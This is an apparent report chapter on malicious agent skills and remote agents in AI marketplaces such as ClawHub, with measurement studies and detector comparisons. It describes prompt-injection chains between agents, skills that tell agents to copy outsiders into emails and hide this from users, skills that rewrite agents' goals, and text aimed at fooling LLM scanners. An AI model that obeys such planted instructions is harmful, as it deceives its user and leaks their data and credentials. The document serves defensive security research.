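An attacker may not need to obtain the token if an agent that holds it will follow the attacker's instructions. *«Агент против агента»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Pillar Security demonstrated this on the live code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit. One agent there read text from strangers but acted with a trusted project member's token. The researchers showed that a prompt injection could make it post a command that started a second agent with wider powers. The second agent could then leak a token with permission to alter proposed code changes. A person still had to approve any change before it was merged, and Google has since fixed the setup. Both agents belonged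 to the project and neither was a malicious hire, but a hotel agent could try the same attack on an assistant that holds a company's tokens.

### Why the customer sees nothing

Suppose the hotel agent sells the guest's passport scan. The company's log records the assistant sending the scan to the address on the agent card and receiving a booking confirmation. An honest agent would have produced the same two entries. Copying the scan does not change the original, and the copy leaves through the provider's network, which the company cannot monitor. With postmark-mcp, by contrast, the harmful line of code was in a package on the user's side, where a reviewer could read it.

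The platform between a customer and a third-party agent may see no more than the customer of what happens to the data. Wu and colleagues point out that OpenAI may be unable to see data once an Action has sent it to a remote server, so OpenAI's tools for deleting a user's data may not reach that copy.

Some misuse leaves evidence. The smuggled questions appeared in the financial assistant's log, and the ten shares would appear in the user's brokerage account. If the hotel agent reuses a token for the expense system, that system can record it. But someone has to check these records, and the reuse may resemble the authorised use because the token is valid.

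If the agent copies data, the company usually can't detect it until the data turns up somewhere else. The company could test for this by booking a room for an invented guest, with an email address that it uses nowhere else. Unexpected mail to that address would show that somebody had passed it on, but not whether it was the hotel agent, another agent further down the chain, or the hotel itself.

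## What has been found in real marketplaces

A malicious skill is easier to expose than a dishonest remote agent, because anyone can download the skill from the registry, read its instructions and run its code on an isolated machine. A remote agent can copy a passport scan without leaving a trace on the customer's side. Security companies and university researchers began examining skills on a large scale in early 2026 and found hundreds of real attacks. All the evidence in this section concerns installed components, and it comes largely from real campaigns.

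The most closely studied marketplace is ClawHub. People run its agent, OpenClaw, on their own computers and often connect it to their email, calendar and chat accounts.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

In early February 2026, Koi, the company that exposed postmark-mcp, examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 of these to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had reached 824.

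The ClawHavoc skills relied on a fake prerequisite. A typical one offered to summarise YouTube videos and had professional-looking documentation, but the documentation claimed that the skill needed a helper program first. The next step depended on the victim's computer:

- **Windows.** The instructions linked to a ZIP archive and supplied its password. Automated scanners could not look inside the locked archive, which contained a trojan that could record keystrokes.
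- **Mac.** The instructions linked to a page with a command to paste into the Terminal. The command displayed an official-looking address while it fetched a program from the attacker's server.

Koi identified the Mac program as Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, server login keys, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The malware already existed, and the new element was an AI agent that might carry out the setup instructions itself or pass them on to a user who trusted it.

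The attackers disguised their skills as tools people were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 posing as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities, 51 as finance and social media tools, and 29 with names that imitated ClawHub's own software. Another 17 claimed to connect an agent to Gmail, Google Calendar and similar services. Later additions included fake security scanners.

Six of the original 341 skills worked differently from the rest. Two searched a prediction market as advertised, but each search also gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Three prompted users to install a fake authentication tool. The last was disguised as a weather tool and sent out OpenClaw's configuration file, where users keep their access keys.

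### A removed skill that came back

ClawHub's first removals stopped the attackers only briefly. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill named "clawhub" that posed as the marketplace's command-line tool and promised faster publishing. Snyk identified it on 2 February, when its page showed 7,743 downloads, and it was gone from the marketplace on 3 February. Later that day, Snyk found a version named "clawdhub1" from the same publisher, which had nearly 100 installations when Snyk published its warning on 4 February.

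Both versions used a fake prerequisite, and the Mac command contacted a server that also appears in Koi's report. The two companies were probably watching the same operation.

Removing the "clawhub" listing had not stopped its publisher. Snyk's *Technical Report* on the skill ecosystem, dated 5 February (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), listed eight confirmed malicious skills that users could still install from ClawHub, two of them from the same account. The researchers also found that at least one attacker was generating skills automatically and had produced more than 40 on the same pattern. Moderators who delete listings one by one will not keep up with automated publishing.

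### Five measurements

Koi sells protection against malicious add-ons, so independent counts are valuable. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the most demanding test of maliciousness in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They collected 98,380 skills from two sites that index public GitHub repositories and searched them for 14 suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in a sealed environment stocked with fake passwords and access keys. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside address. Two reviewers examined the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

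Two other academic teams covered more skills but relied on reading them. In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a scanner to flag 620 skills across seven registries, and reviewers confirmed 400. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) reviewed 359 flagged skills from three marketplaces and judged 131 malicious. Of these, 49 had an obvious purpose, for example because they were labelled as stealers, and 82 had a harmless-looking function that concealed it. The 82 matter most because users might install them by mistake.

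For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected real attacks for testing detectors. They started from public reports of malicious skills on ClawHub and recovered deleted skills from the history of code repositories. The resulting 703 skills show how attackers work, but not how common attacks are.

| Study | Skills examined | How researchers confirmed a case | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
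| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two index sites, January 2026 | Pattern search, test run, two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 from seven registries | Scanner, then reviewers | 400 | 0.27% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 from three marketplaces | Scanner, then two reviewers | 131 (82 hidden) | 0.10% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 from ClawHub, February 2026 | Scanner, then manual review of some flagged skills | 76 | 1.9% |
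| Guo and colleagues | Skills already reported as malicious, and related ones | Two reviewers | 703 | None |

These studies cover only skills. Liu and colleagues excluded MCP servers, and none of the five studies examined remote agents. A malicious hotel agent that a travel assistant called over A2A would therefore not appear in any of the counts.

### Why the shares run from 0.1% to 17%

According to Unit 42, the security company Bitdefender reported in early February that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed carried malicious payloads. This is the highest published share, around 170 times the share Etteib and colleagues found.

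Differences between marketplaces explain only part of this gap. The shares vary nearly as much when the comparison covers ClawHub alone:

| Count | Period (2026) | ClawHub skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | Platform's first weeks | Not given | Not given | About 17% |
| Koi, first count | Early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, second count | 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
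| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | About March | 37,858 | 230 | 0.6% |
| Etteib and colleagues | Not specified | 30,228 | 48 | 0.16% |

The results depend heavily on when the marketplace was surveyed. The February counts were made during a mass upload of malware. ClawHub then removed many of the malicious skills and began screening new ones with VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines. Tens of thousands of other skills also arrived, which lowered the malicious share even where the number of attacks stayed the same. Later surveys therefore mainly measure what remained after the clean-up.

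But timing cannot explain why Koi found 341 malicious skills and Snyk only 76 within days of each other. Most of that difference probably comes from how much checking each team did. Snyk's scanner found critical security issues in 534 skills, or 13.4% of its sample, which is close to Koi's share. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to review every flagged skill by hand, and the 76 are only the ones they confirmed. (A critical issue is not proof of malice, so the true number in their sample probably lies between 76 and 534.)

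Counting copies separately can also increase a total severalfold. Koi counted each listing separately, so 28 nearly identical "auto-updaters" added 28 to its total. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 known malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 remained after they removed exact duplicates. They also removed duplicates from their survey of the seven registries. Counting listings is sensible for estimating what a user might run into, but counting distinct skills is better for estimating how many attacks a defender must recognise.

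Researchers also disagree about what is malicious. The two reviewers in Etteib and colleagues' study did not agree on a verdict for 121 of the 359 flagged skills. They put another 80 in a separate class for security-testing tools, which can attack other people's systems but do not target the user who installs them. Guo and colleagues treat two skills that tried to rewrite an agent's purpose as serious attacks on the agent's goals. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also count these skills as malicious, but note that the skills took no malicious action as such.

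Some confusion comes from misquoted figures. Wang and colleagues credit Snyk with documenting 1,467 malicious payloads on ClawHub, but in Snyk's report that number refers to skills with less severe security issues. Many of those issues could be innocent mistakes, such as careless handling of passwords.

The low shares are best read as minimums. Liu and colleagues tested each skill for only 60 seconds, so they would have missed a trigger set for a later date. They re-examined a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and judged 1.9% of that sample to be missed attacks, which suggests about 80 more in total. Another 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers, but they did not establish how many of those were harmful. If all of them were, the malicious share would rise from 0.16% to about 4%. That seems unlikely, because they also report that pattern-only scanners were right at most 1.1% of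 the time.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating Liu and colleagues' work. Wang and colleagues could retrieve only 57 of the 157 skills, because the registries had removed all 157 at Liu and colleagues' request. When they ran the published detection software on those 57, it detected only six. Its failure to detect the other 51 is more worrying than the missing skills, although some attacks may have stopped working once the attackers' servers went offline.

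A count of zero can also be misleading. Etteib and colleagues found no malicious skills among 2,512 from Skills.sh, but Wang and colleagues found seven among 30,789. At the rate Wang and colleagues found, a sample of 2,512 would contain no malicious skills more than half the time.

A user's risk depends on the kind of skill they look for, so no single percentage applies to everyone. Someone who searched ClawHub for a cryptocurrency wallet in February faced a much higher risk than the average suggests, because attackers had concentrated their listings in that category.

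### What install counts leave out

The 7,743 downloads of "clawhub", like the install counts of the Paperclip skills, don't reliably indicate the number of victims. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate such figures, as Orca did in its experiment.

A real installation may still do no harm. To lose any data to "clawhub", the user or agent also had to carry out the fake prerequisite. If $I$ is the number of recorded installs, $d$ the share that represent distinct users, and $r$ the share of those users whose computers ran the harmful step, the number of victims is

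$$V = I \times d \times r$$

The 7,743 downloads would mean about 390 victims if $d = 0.5$ and $r = 0.1$, but only about eight if $d = 0.1$ and $r = 0.01$. Snyk gives neither share, so its figures fit both a serious outbreak and a minor one. The download count may also be too low, for example if people copied the skill from outside the marketplace.

News reports often don't distinguish between downloads and victims. For example, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* included the Paperclip campaign's 1.7 million downloads in a headline about victims.

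Even a reliable count of victims would not measure the losses, because one stolen password to a company's cloud account could do more financial damage than a hundred infected home computers.

### What the attackers wanted

Most attackers wanted data they could sell or use to steal money. Wang and colleagues classified 359 of their 400 confirmed skills (89.8%) as data theft. Etteib and colleagues found 82 hidden skills, of which 35 stole passwords and other secrets and 34 installed malware. The rest disabled safety controls, spied on conversations, connected the agent to an attacker's server or planted hidden instructions.

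Some of the thefts required very little code. One skill in Etteib and colleagues' sample analysed stocks but sent every request through the attacker's server, which could read the user's queries and alter the replies. Another offered to prepare a software project for release. It collected all files likely to contain a password or key and uploaded them to what it described as the team's shared storage.

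Liu and colleagues found a smaller group of skills that mainly tried to control the agent. One email skill told the agent to copy an outsider into messages and not to mention this to the user, much as postmark-mcp did in code. Another barred the agent from using the tool for asking its user questions. Of the 157 skills, 110 downloaded and ran outside code without overriding the agent's instructions, 16 relied on overriding instructions without downloading outside code, and eight did both.

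Among their 703 skills, Guo and colleagues found 12 attacks with no close equivalent in ordinary software packages. One added a command to the agent's startup settings, so that after a single use, the agent would fetch and run the attacker's code at the start of every session, even if the user never called the skill again. Two skills that rewrote the agent's purpose also told it to collect other agents' system prompts and spread the new purpose to them. Guo and colleagues do not report that any agent managed to spread it.

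### How few attackers there were

One publisher accounted for 85 of Liu and colleagues' 157 malicious skills, or 54.1%. It used a single template to imitate 85 brands in 15 industries. The publisher told users that the skills never transmitted their credentials, but each skill ran code from an outside server. Without this publisher, about 0.07% of the skills in the study would have been malicious, less than half the reported figure.

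Guo and colleagues' sample is even more concentrated. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 skills (81%), and 86.3% of the skills used a fake prerequisite. A single cryptocurrency theft campaign supplied 247 of the 703 (35%). The collection method somewhat exaggerates this concentration, because whenever the researchers found a malicious skill, they also looked for others by the same account.

Account names can also hide a connection between attackers. Etteib and colleagues found five groups of skills that appeared to come from unrelated authors but used the same attacker-controlled web domain. The groups contained only 19 skills in total. Marketplaces may have spotted and removed mass campaigns more easily, leaving smaller operations that each look like an isolated case.

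### What got past ClawHub's new checks

After the February attacks, ClawHub added VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42 then looked for malicious skills that remained available between February and May, and found five. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered the discovery in June.

Two of the five were presented as assistants for TradingView, a site for tracking financial markets. They were published on 17 May and used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, with a new server and a different password stealer. One had a "Pass" verdict from ClawHub and the other had no verdict, although Koi had publicly described the trick three months earlier.

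A third skill hid its malware command at the start of a file and followed it with 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip files that large. The security company JFrog disclosed this skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May, so gaps in scanning alone don't explain the delay in removing it.

The remaining two skills made money without stealing passwords:

- **Money-radar** advised people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Each time someone used it, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site and had to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time.
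- **Letssendit** told agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's digital wallet to launch a new token. The operator bought tokens at the lowest price before giving any to the agents. When the token went on public sale, outsiders could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand, and the operator could sell to them at a profit.

Money-radar is a borderline case, since many legitimate comparison sites earn commissions. Its secrecy and its use of a domain already linked to malware make it worse than ordinary advertising. Letssendit is more clearly fraudulent, and it depends on many users' agents following one stranger's instructions. Unit 42 does not estimate the losses from either.

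ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts involved. Unit 42 does not report how many skills it examined, so these five skills show that the checks had gaps but not how large they were. Unit 42 is also not fully independent of Koi, because its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, now lists Koi's software among its own products.

Wang and colleagues found 262 of their 400 malicious skills on ClawHub, Skills.sh and Skills Directory, three other registries that advertise some form of scanning. They describe these skills as previously undisclosed.

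### Reports from the second half of 2026

The attacks continued after the publicity in February. In July, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reported that the security company ESET had seen a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets.

VirusTotal has published the largest recent collection. Its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) follows an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills. Submitted files are not a random sample of any marketplace, so even a precise count of the malicious ones would not show how common malicious skills are among those listed.

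In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a report from the security company Acronis. The number in the headline is lower than Koi's second count from February. The two counts may include many of the same skills, so adding them together would be a mistake.

The clearest recent evidence concerns a campaign that AIR described on 26 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), an attacker had been publishing supposedly improved copies of popular coding skills since July. Each copy included a genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, so a check of the updater's signature would have found nothing wrong. When the updater started, it loaded a malicious file from the same folder, and that file installed MopsStealer.

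AIR counted 487 public repositories that still contained the malware after the attacker's original account was gone. Of these, 413 were forks, or copies of someone else's project. Another 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had added the malware using a stolen GitHub token. Someone who trusted one of those developers could have received the malware from an account with a genuine history. One of the malicious skills was still on Skills.sh, where its page showed three passed security audits.

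## What inspection can and cannot catch

Marketplace operators and researchers mainly inspect agent listings by searching their files for known patterns, having a language model read their instructions, running them in an isolated environment, or asking a person to review them. Evidence on how well these methods work comes from laboratory benchmarks and scans of live marketplaces. Nearly all of it concerns skills, because inspectors can examine very little of a remote agent.

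### Four kinds of inspection

Wang and colleagues give an example of this difficulty using a skill for troubleshooting remote access. Its instructions tell the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle. A settings file contains an upload address and a command that copies the user's Amazon cloud credentials into the bundle. A script then sends the bundle to that address. Each file could belong to a legitimate troubleshooting tool, and the theft is clear only to someone who reads all three together.

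A pattern-matching scanner searches the files for listed warning signs, such as commands that run a program, read a password file or contact a server, and returns the matching lines, often with a severity score. In the troubleshooting skill, it would find a credential read in one file and an upload in another, but it could not connect the two if it treated each file separately. Pattern matching also misses harmful steps written in ordinary language, and code that does something dangerous through a library that isn't on the list.

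Antivirus engines have the same gap. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a ClawHub skill called "Yahoo Finance" that no antivirus engine flagged, because the package contained almost no code. Its setup instructions included a fake prerequisite like ClawHavoc's. When VirusTotal checked the required program separately, several engines detected it as a trojan.

A language model can read the setup steps. VirusTotal gives the whole skill, including any scripts, to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which briefly describes what the skill does rather than what it claims to do. The model identified the forced download in "Yahoo Finance". However, the attacker wrote the text the model reads, so a plausible explanation may convince it that a troubleshooting tool needs cloud credentials. Some files also contain instructions aimed at the model itself. The scan also cannot catch changes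 made to a web page afterward, as in AIR's experiment.

In a trial run, a live agent uses the skill inside a sealed environment. Zenity stocks its environment with fake credentials and files, then records which domains the skill contacts, which packages it installs, which files it opens and what the agent does. It bases its verdict on how this record compares with the skill's stated purpose. If the fake Amazon credentials leave the environment, the inspector has direct evidence of theft. But a trial run can't reveal behaviour that doesn't occur during it, and repeating the run helps little when the attacker controls what triggers that behaviour. Wang and colleagues note that some malicious programs can detect a test environment and do nothing harmful there, and that others may escape it and damage the inspector's computer.

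*The Devil Wears Markdown* measured how much a trial run adds. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are real) and recall $R$ (the share of malicious skills that the detector flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports that a language model scored 0.70 and raised 21 false alarms when it saw only a skill's content. Adding pattern-matching results cut the false alarms to three, but recall fell to 35%. Adding the record of a trial run instead raised the score to 0.85. Given both, the model scored 0.89, with 85% recall and five false alarms.

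A human reviewer usually sees only what a scanner has already flagged. The reviewer reads the files and returns a verdict, and can ask why a troubleshooting tool would need cloud credentials. This review takes time, and Wang and colleagues left Liu and colleagues' malicious skills out of their benchmark partly because the surviving repositories averaged more than 4,000 files, too many to check by hand.

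Reviewers also disagree. In Etteib and colleagues' study, two reviewers with three and five years of security experience could not settle a third of their cases. Wang and colleagues had a more experienced colleague decide whenever their two reviewers differed, so every skill got a label, but that label could still be wrong. Reading a skill more carefully won't resolve the cases that depend on a program it downloads from elsewhere.

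With a remote hotel agent, all four methods have only the agent card, which is what SECCARD examines, and the replies to trial bookings.

### Three detectors that combine these methods

MalSkills, the scanner that Wang and colleagues built, tries to reconnect evidence from different files:

1. Fixed rules and a language model each list the sensitive operations in the skill, such as reading a file or contacting a server.
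2. The scanner traces what each operation acts on and builds a graph of the connections. In the troubleshooting skill, the graph links the credentials to the bundle and the bundle to the upload.
3. Fixed patterns and a language model then search the graph for harmful chains.

The language model matters most in the last step. When MalSkills ran that step without it, it wrongly flagged 49 of 100 harmless skills instead of 5, because downloading and running an installer is normal for some skills and an attack in others. The choice of model also matters. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 95 of 100 malicious skills but wrongly flagged 24 harmless ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 70 and wrongly flagged 14.

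Locate-and-Judge, a detector by Etteib and colleagues, is designed to be cheap. It uses attention, the weights that determine how strongly a language model draws on each part of a text. A hidden instruction works only if the agent's model attends to it, so it should rank high in attention even among many legitimate instructions. The detector splits a skill into passages, runs a very small model over all of them, and sends the five that received the most attention to a larger model, which judges whether any is malicious. Scanning 134,934 skills this way cost about $34, compared with an estimated $76 for running the larger model on everything.

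*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng et al., 2026) presents a detector designed to run on a company's own computers, so that private code need not be sent to an outside service. Fixed rules first collect suspicious behaviour from all the files in a skill. A small language model then reads the skill's main file and infers which abilities its stated purpose requires. A deployment tool needs network access, for example, but a document formatter may not. Finally, the model compares the suspicious behaviour with the abilities it inferred. Without the inference step, recall on one benchmark fell from 96% to 29%.

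The table compares the three detectors on fixed test collections and on live marketplaces. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that a detector flags.

| Detector | Test collection | Recall | False-positive rate | Live marketplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkills | 100 malicious and 100 popular harmless skills | 92% | 5% | Reviewers confirmed 400 of 620 flagged skills |
| Locate-and-Judge | 21 malicious and 120 harmless skills | 52% | 0% | Reviewers confirmed 131 of 359 flagged skills |
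| SkillLite | Guo and colleagues' benchmark | 87% | 5% | No live scan |
| | SkillTrustBench | 96% | 5% | |
| | 157 real malicious and 299 harmless skills | 74% | 5% | |

SkillLite did worst on the real attacks, which Liu and colleagues had collected from public registries. Most of its errors there were missed attacks. Ou and colleagues suggest that the harmful behaviour in these skills often fitted their stated purpose. Real attackers have good reason to choose a stated purpose that explains the permissions they need.

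Etteib and colleagues' live scan flagged 359 skills: 131 malicious skills, 27 clear false alarms, 80 security-testing tools and 121 unresolved cases. They report a precision of 83%, which counts only the malicious skills and clear false alarms. Dividing the 131 malicious skills by all 359 would give 36%. If the testing tools were still excluded but every unresolved case were harmless, precision would be 47%.

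Locate-and-Judge also found 68 of the 82 disguised malicious skills, compared with 37 when the same larger model read each skill in full. This suggests that long stretches of innocent documentation make the model more likely to miss malicious content. But the 82 include only disguised skills that the researchers found and confirmed, so nobody knows what share of all such skills either method would catch. In the laboratory test, Locate-and-Judge caught only one more skill than judging every passage did, 11 compared with 10.

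### One scanner, very different scores

Several teams have tested Skill Scanner, a free tool from Cisco that can run with or without a language model. Their results show that one accuracy figure means little by itself. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

| Test | Without a language model | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 200 skills | Not tested | 96%, 23% |
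| Guo and colleagues' benchmark, run by Ou and colleagues | 26%, 12% | 91%, 46% |
| Liu and colleagues' real attacks, run by Ou and colleagues | 7%, 4% | 82%, 26% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91%, 55% | 85%, 67% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | 2.5%, 1.1% | Not tested |

The teams used different skills and language models, and probably different thresholds for counting a warning as an alarm. In tests without a language model, higher recall always came with a higher false-positive rate, but among tests with one, the test with the highest recall had the lowest false-positive rate.

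*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested detectors on skills from sources absent from their training data. A simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector, run on fixed rules alone, flagged under 1% of the harmless skills but caught none of the malicious ones. No detector in the test combined high recall with few false alarms. *SkillScreen* (2026) likewise found that every trained detector raised far more false alarms on harmless skills from unfamiliar sources. A growing marketplace constantly receives skills from unfamiliar publishers, so these results are probably a better guide to practical use than tests on familiar sources.

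Cautious scanners raise few false alarms but miss most malicious skills. On Guo and colleagues' benchmark of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, VirusTotal wrongly flagged four harmless skills and caught 21.6% of the malicious ones. Snyk's scanner wrongly flagged 82 and caught 28.7%.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when malicious entries are rare. Suppose a marketplace lists 100,000 entries, of which 160 are malicious, and its detector has 97% recall and a 1.7% false-positive rate. The detector catches about 155 of the malicious entries but also flags about 1,700 of the 99,840 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

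These figures come from separate studies, and the combination is only an illustration. The share of malicious entries is roughly what Liu and colleagues found among skills, while the detector's rates are those of GPT-5.5 on agent cards in the SECCARD tests. In general, if $b$ is the share of entries that are malicious, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

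The next table applies this formula to the same imaginary marketplace, using rates from several tests.

| Detector and test | Malicious entries caught (of 160) | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on agent cards | 155 | 1,697 | 8% |
| MalSkills on its own benchmark | 147 | 4,992 | 3% |
| SkillLite on real attacks | 118 | 4,792 | 2% |
| VirusTotal on Guo and colleagues' benchmark | 35 | 100 | 26% |

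At ten minutes each, GPT-5.5's 1,852 alarms would take one reviewer about 309 hours, or nearly eight working weeks. A large operator could manage that once, but new entries and updates keep arriving. An operator could instead block every flagged entry automatically, but that would exclude about eleven entries from honest publishers for each malicious one. At 97% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.16% for half of the alarms to be real.

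On live marketplaces, MalSkills wrongly flagged at most 220 of about 150,000 skills, or 0.15%, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms were real. At its benchmark false-positive rate of 5%, it would have wrongly flagged about 7,500. The popular harmless skills in the benchmark were probably harder to judge than the average listing, since useful skills often install software and handle passwords. Benchmarks can therefore make a detector look worse than it is in practice, as well as better. Nobody reviewed the 149,488 skills that MalSkills did not flag in the live scan, so the number of malicious skills it missed is unknown.

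Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms but lets more malicious skills through. In Etteib and colleagues' live scan, Locate-and-Judge and the full reading by the larger model flagged 133 skills in common, and only three of those were clear false alarms. But those 133 included only 59 of the 131 confirmed malicious skills, so an operator that acted only when both methods raised an alarm would have left the other 72 on the marketplace.

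### Disagreement between scanners

ClawHub runs three scanners on each skill. VirusTotal looks for known malware, a static scanner looks for dangerous patterns, and SkillSpector, run with a language model, looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares the scanners' results for 67,453 skills listed on 31 May 2026. The team came from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so it was partly studying its own products.

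At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, or 53%. For 82% of those, only one scanner raised the alarm, and all three agreed on just 468. To measure the overlap between two scanners, Koc and colleagues divided the number of skills that both flagged by the number that either flagged:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

No pair scored above 0.104, which is only slightly more agreement than chance would produce.

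An automated reviewer called ClawScan then assesses each skill using the scanners' results and information about the skill's publisher and origin. It uses GPT-5.5 for almost every skill. ClawScan labelled 61.9% of skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of those 206, but SkillSpector had flagged only 14. Fifty had not been flagged by any scanner.

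Given these numbers, two simple policies are unworkable. Blocking every skill that any scanner flagged would remove more than half of ClawHub's catalogue and stop 156 of the 206 malicious skills. Blocking only the skills that all three flagged would stop at most 14. Both calculations assume ClawScan's labels are correct, but no person checked them for this study. Koc and colleagues caution against treating the labels as established fact, and Holzbauer and colleagues treat marketplace scan results as alerts for the same reason.

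The scanners disagree partly because they check for different things. One skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer received SkillSpector's maximum risk score of 100 because it uses the user's login session. ClawScan rated the same skill clean because it discloses this. Another skill, from a known OpenClaw maintainer, controls a Roku television device. ClawScan labelled it suspicious because it also accepts commands through channels that its description barely mentions. A company deciding whether to install either skill needs to know why it was flagged.

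Scanners often report different risks in the same skill. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) compared the kinds of risk that scanners reported in 386 marketplace skills, using the same overlap measure. The average overlap with Gen's Agent Trust Hub was 0.169 for Snyk and 0.052 for SkillSpector. Agent Trust Hub alone reported 72.3% of all the risks that the four scanners found. Adding SkillSpector raised this to 91.5%, and adding Snyk raised it to 100%, so the fourth scanner, from Socket, added no new risks. These percentages count all warnings, whether or not they were correct, but the results suggest that an operator should choose scanners that cover different risks rather than simply add more scanners.

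### What marketplaces check

Current checks range from several scanners to none at all:

| Marketplace | Checks at listing | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Three scanners, then ClawScan's verdict | Moderators can take down malicious skills |
| Skills.sh | Scanners from Gen, Socket and Snyk | The operator removed the Paperclip skills after an outside report |
| Official MCP Registry | Publisher's account or web domain, with no scan of the code | Maintainers can block entries that users report |
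| Unnamed marketplace that Orca tested | One scan | A second scan once the skill becomes popular |

ClawHub checks skills before they enter the catalogue. Having ClawHub sign the skills that pass was still only a proposal when Koc and colleagues wrote. They also describe SkillSpector's findings as advice that does not block installation by itself, so the user has to decide whether a skill with a warning is worth the risk.

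A widely repeated claim is that nine out of eleven MCP marketplaces accept malicious entries without review. *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026) used it to compare these marketplaces with npm in 2011, and Tom's Hardware also reported it. Both relied on research by the security company OX Security.

In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* first reported that the company had "poisoned" nine of eleven MCP registries with a malicious test entry. The announcement was mainly about how MCP software starts programs on a user's computer, which OX considers a serious flaw and Anthropic considers intended behaviour. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, a summary for security managers, adds that the nine registries accepted the entry without review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it.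 Neither document names the nine or explains what happened with the eleventh.

All these reports therefore go back to one test by a company that sells security products. The test shows that an outsider could get a malicious entry past whatever checks the nine had at submission, but not how long the entry would have lasted once users or moderators noticed it, or whether the nine account for much of what people install.

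## What app stores and extension stores learned

OX Security's test suggests that many MCP registries list whatever a publisher submits. Apple, Google and Amazon have for years reviewed outside developers' software before listing it, so their stores offer a longer record of what such review achieves. The evidence comes from real attacks, researchers' tests on live stores and the operators' statistics. None of it concerns AI agents, and it applies to them only where they work like the software in those stores.

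### The app-store model

Suppose the Lisbon traveller installs a hotel app on a phone. Its developer had to register with Apple or Google, which can close the developer's account if the app turns out to be harmful. Reviewers and automated tools checked the app before it appeared in the store. The developer also had to declare which protected data and functions the app uses, such as location, contacts or the camera. The phone's operating system enforces that list and keeps the app's files separate from those of other apps. If Apple or Google later finds that the app is malicious, the company can remove it from the store and sometimes disable it on users' phones.

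Permissions and isolation keep working even if reviewers miss malicious code. A hotel app without permission to read contacts cannot read them, no matter how well its developer hid the code that tries.

Early versions of the major app stores did not vet apps, and Google argued at the time that "open systems win", according to *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022). Since 2012, Google has added more and more checks to the Android store.

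### What the official figures leave out

Google (2026) published its 2025 figures in February, and Apple followed in May with *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).

| In 2025 | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before listing | Over 2 million of 9.1 million submissions | Over 1.75 million apps |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,000 | Over 80,000 |
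| Privacy problems | Over 443,000 submissions rejected | Over 255,000 apps denied excessive access to sensitive data |
| Fake ratings and reviews blocked | Nearly 195 million | 160 million |
| Removed for turning fraudulent after approval | Nearly 59,000 apps | Not given |

These totals show how much the operators blocked, but not how much they missed. If developers submit $A$ bad apps and the operator detects a share $d$ of them, then

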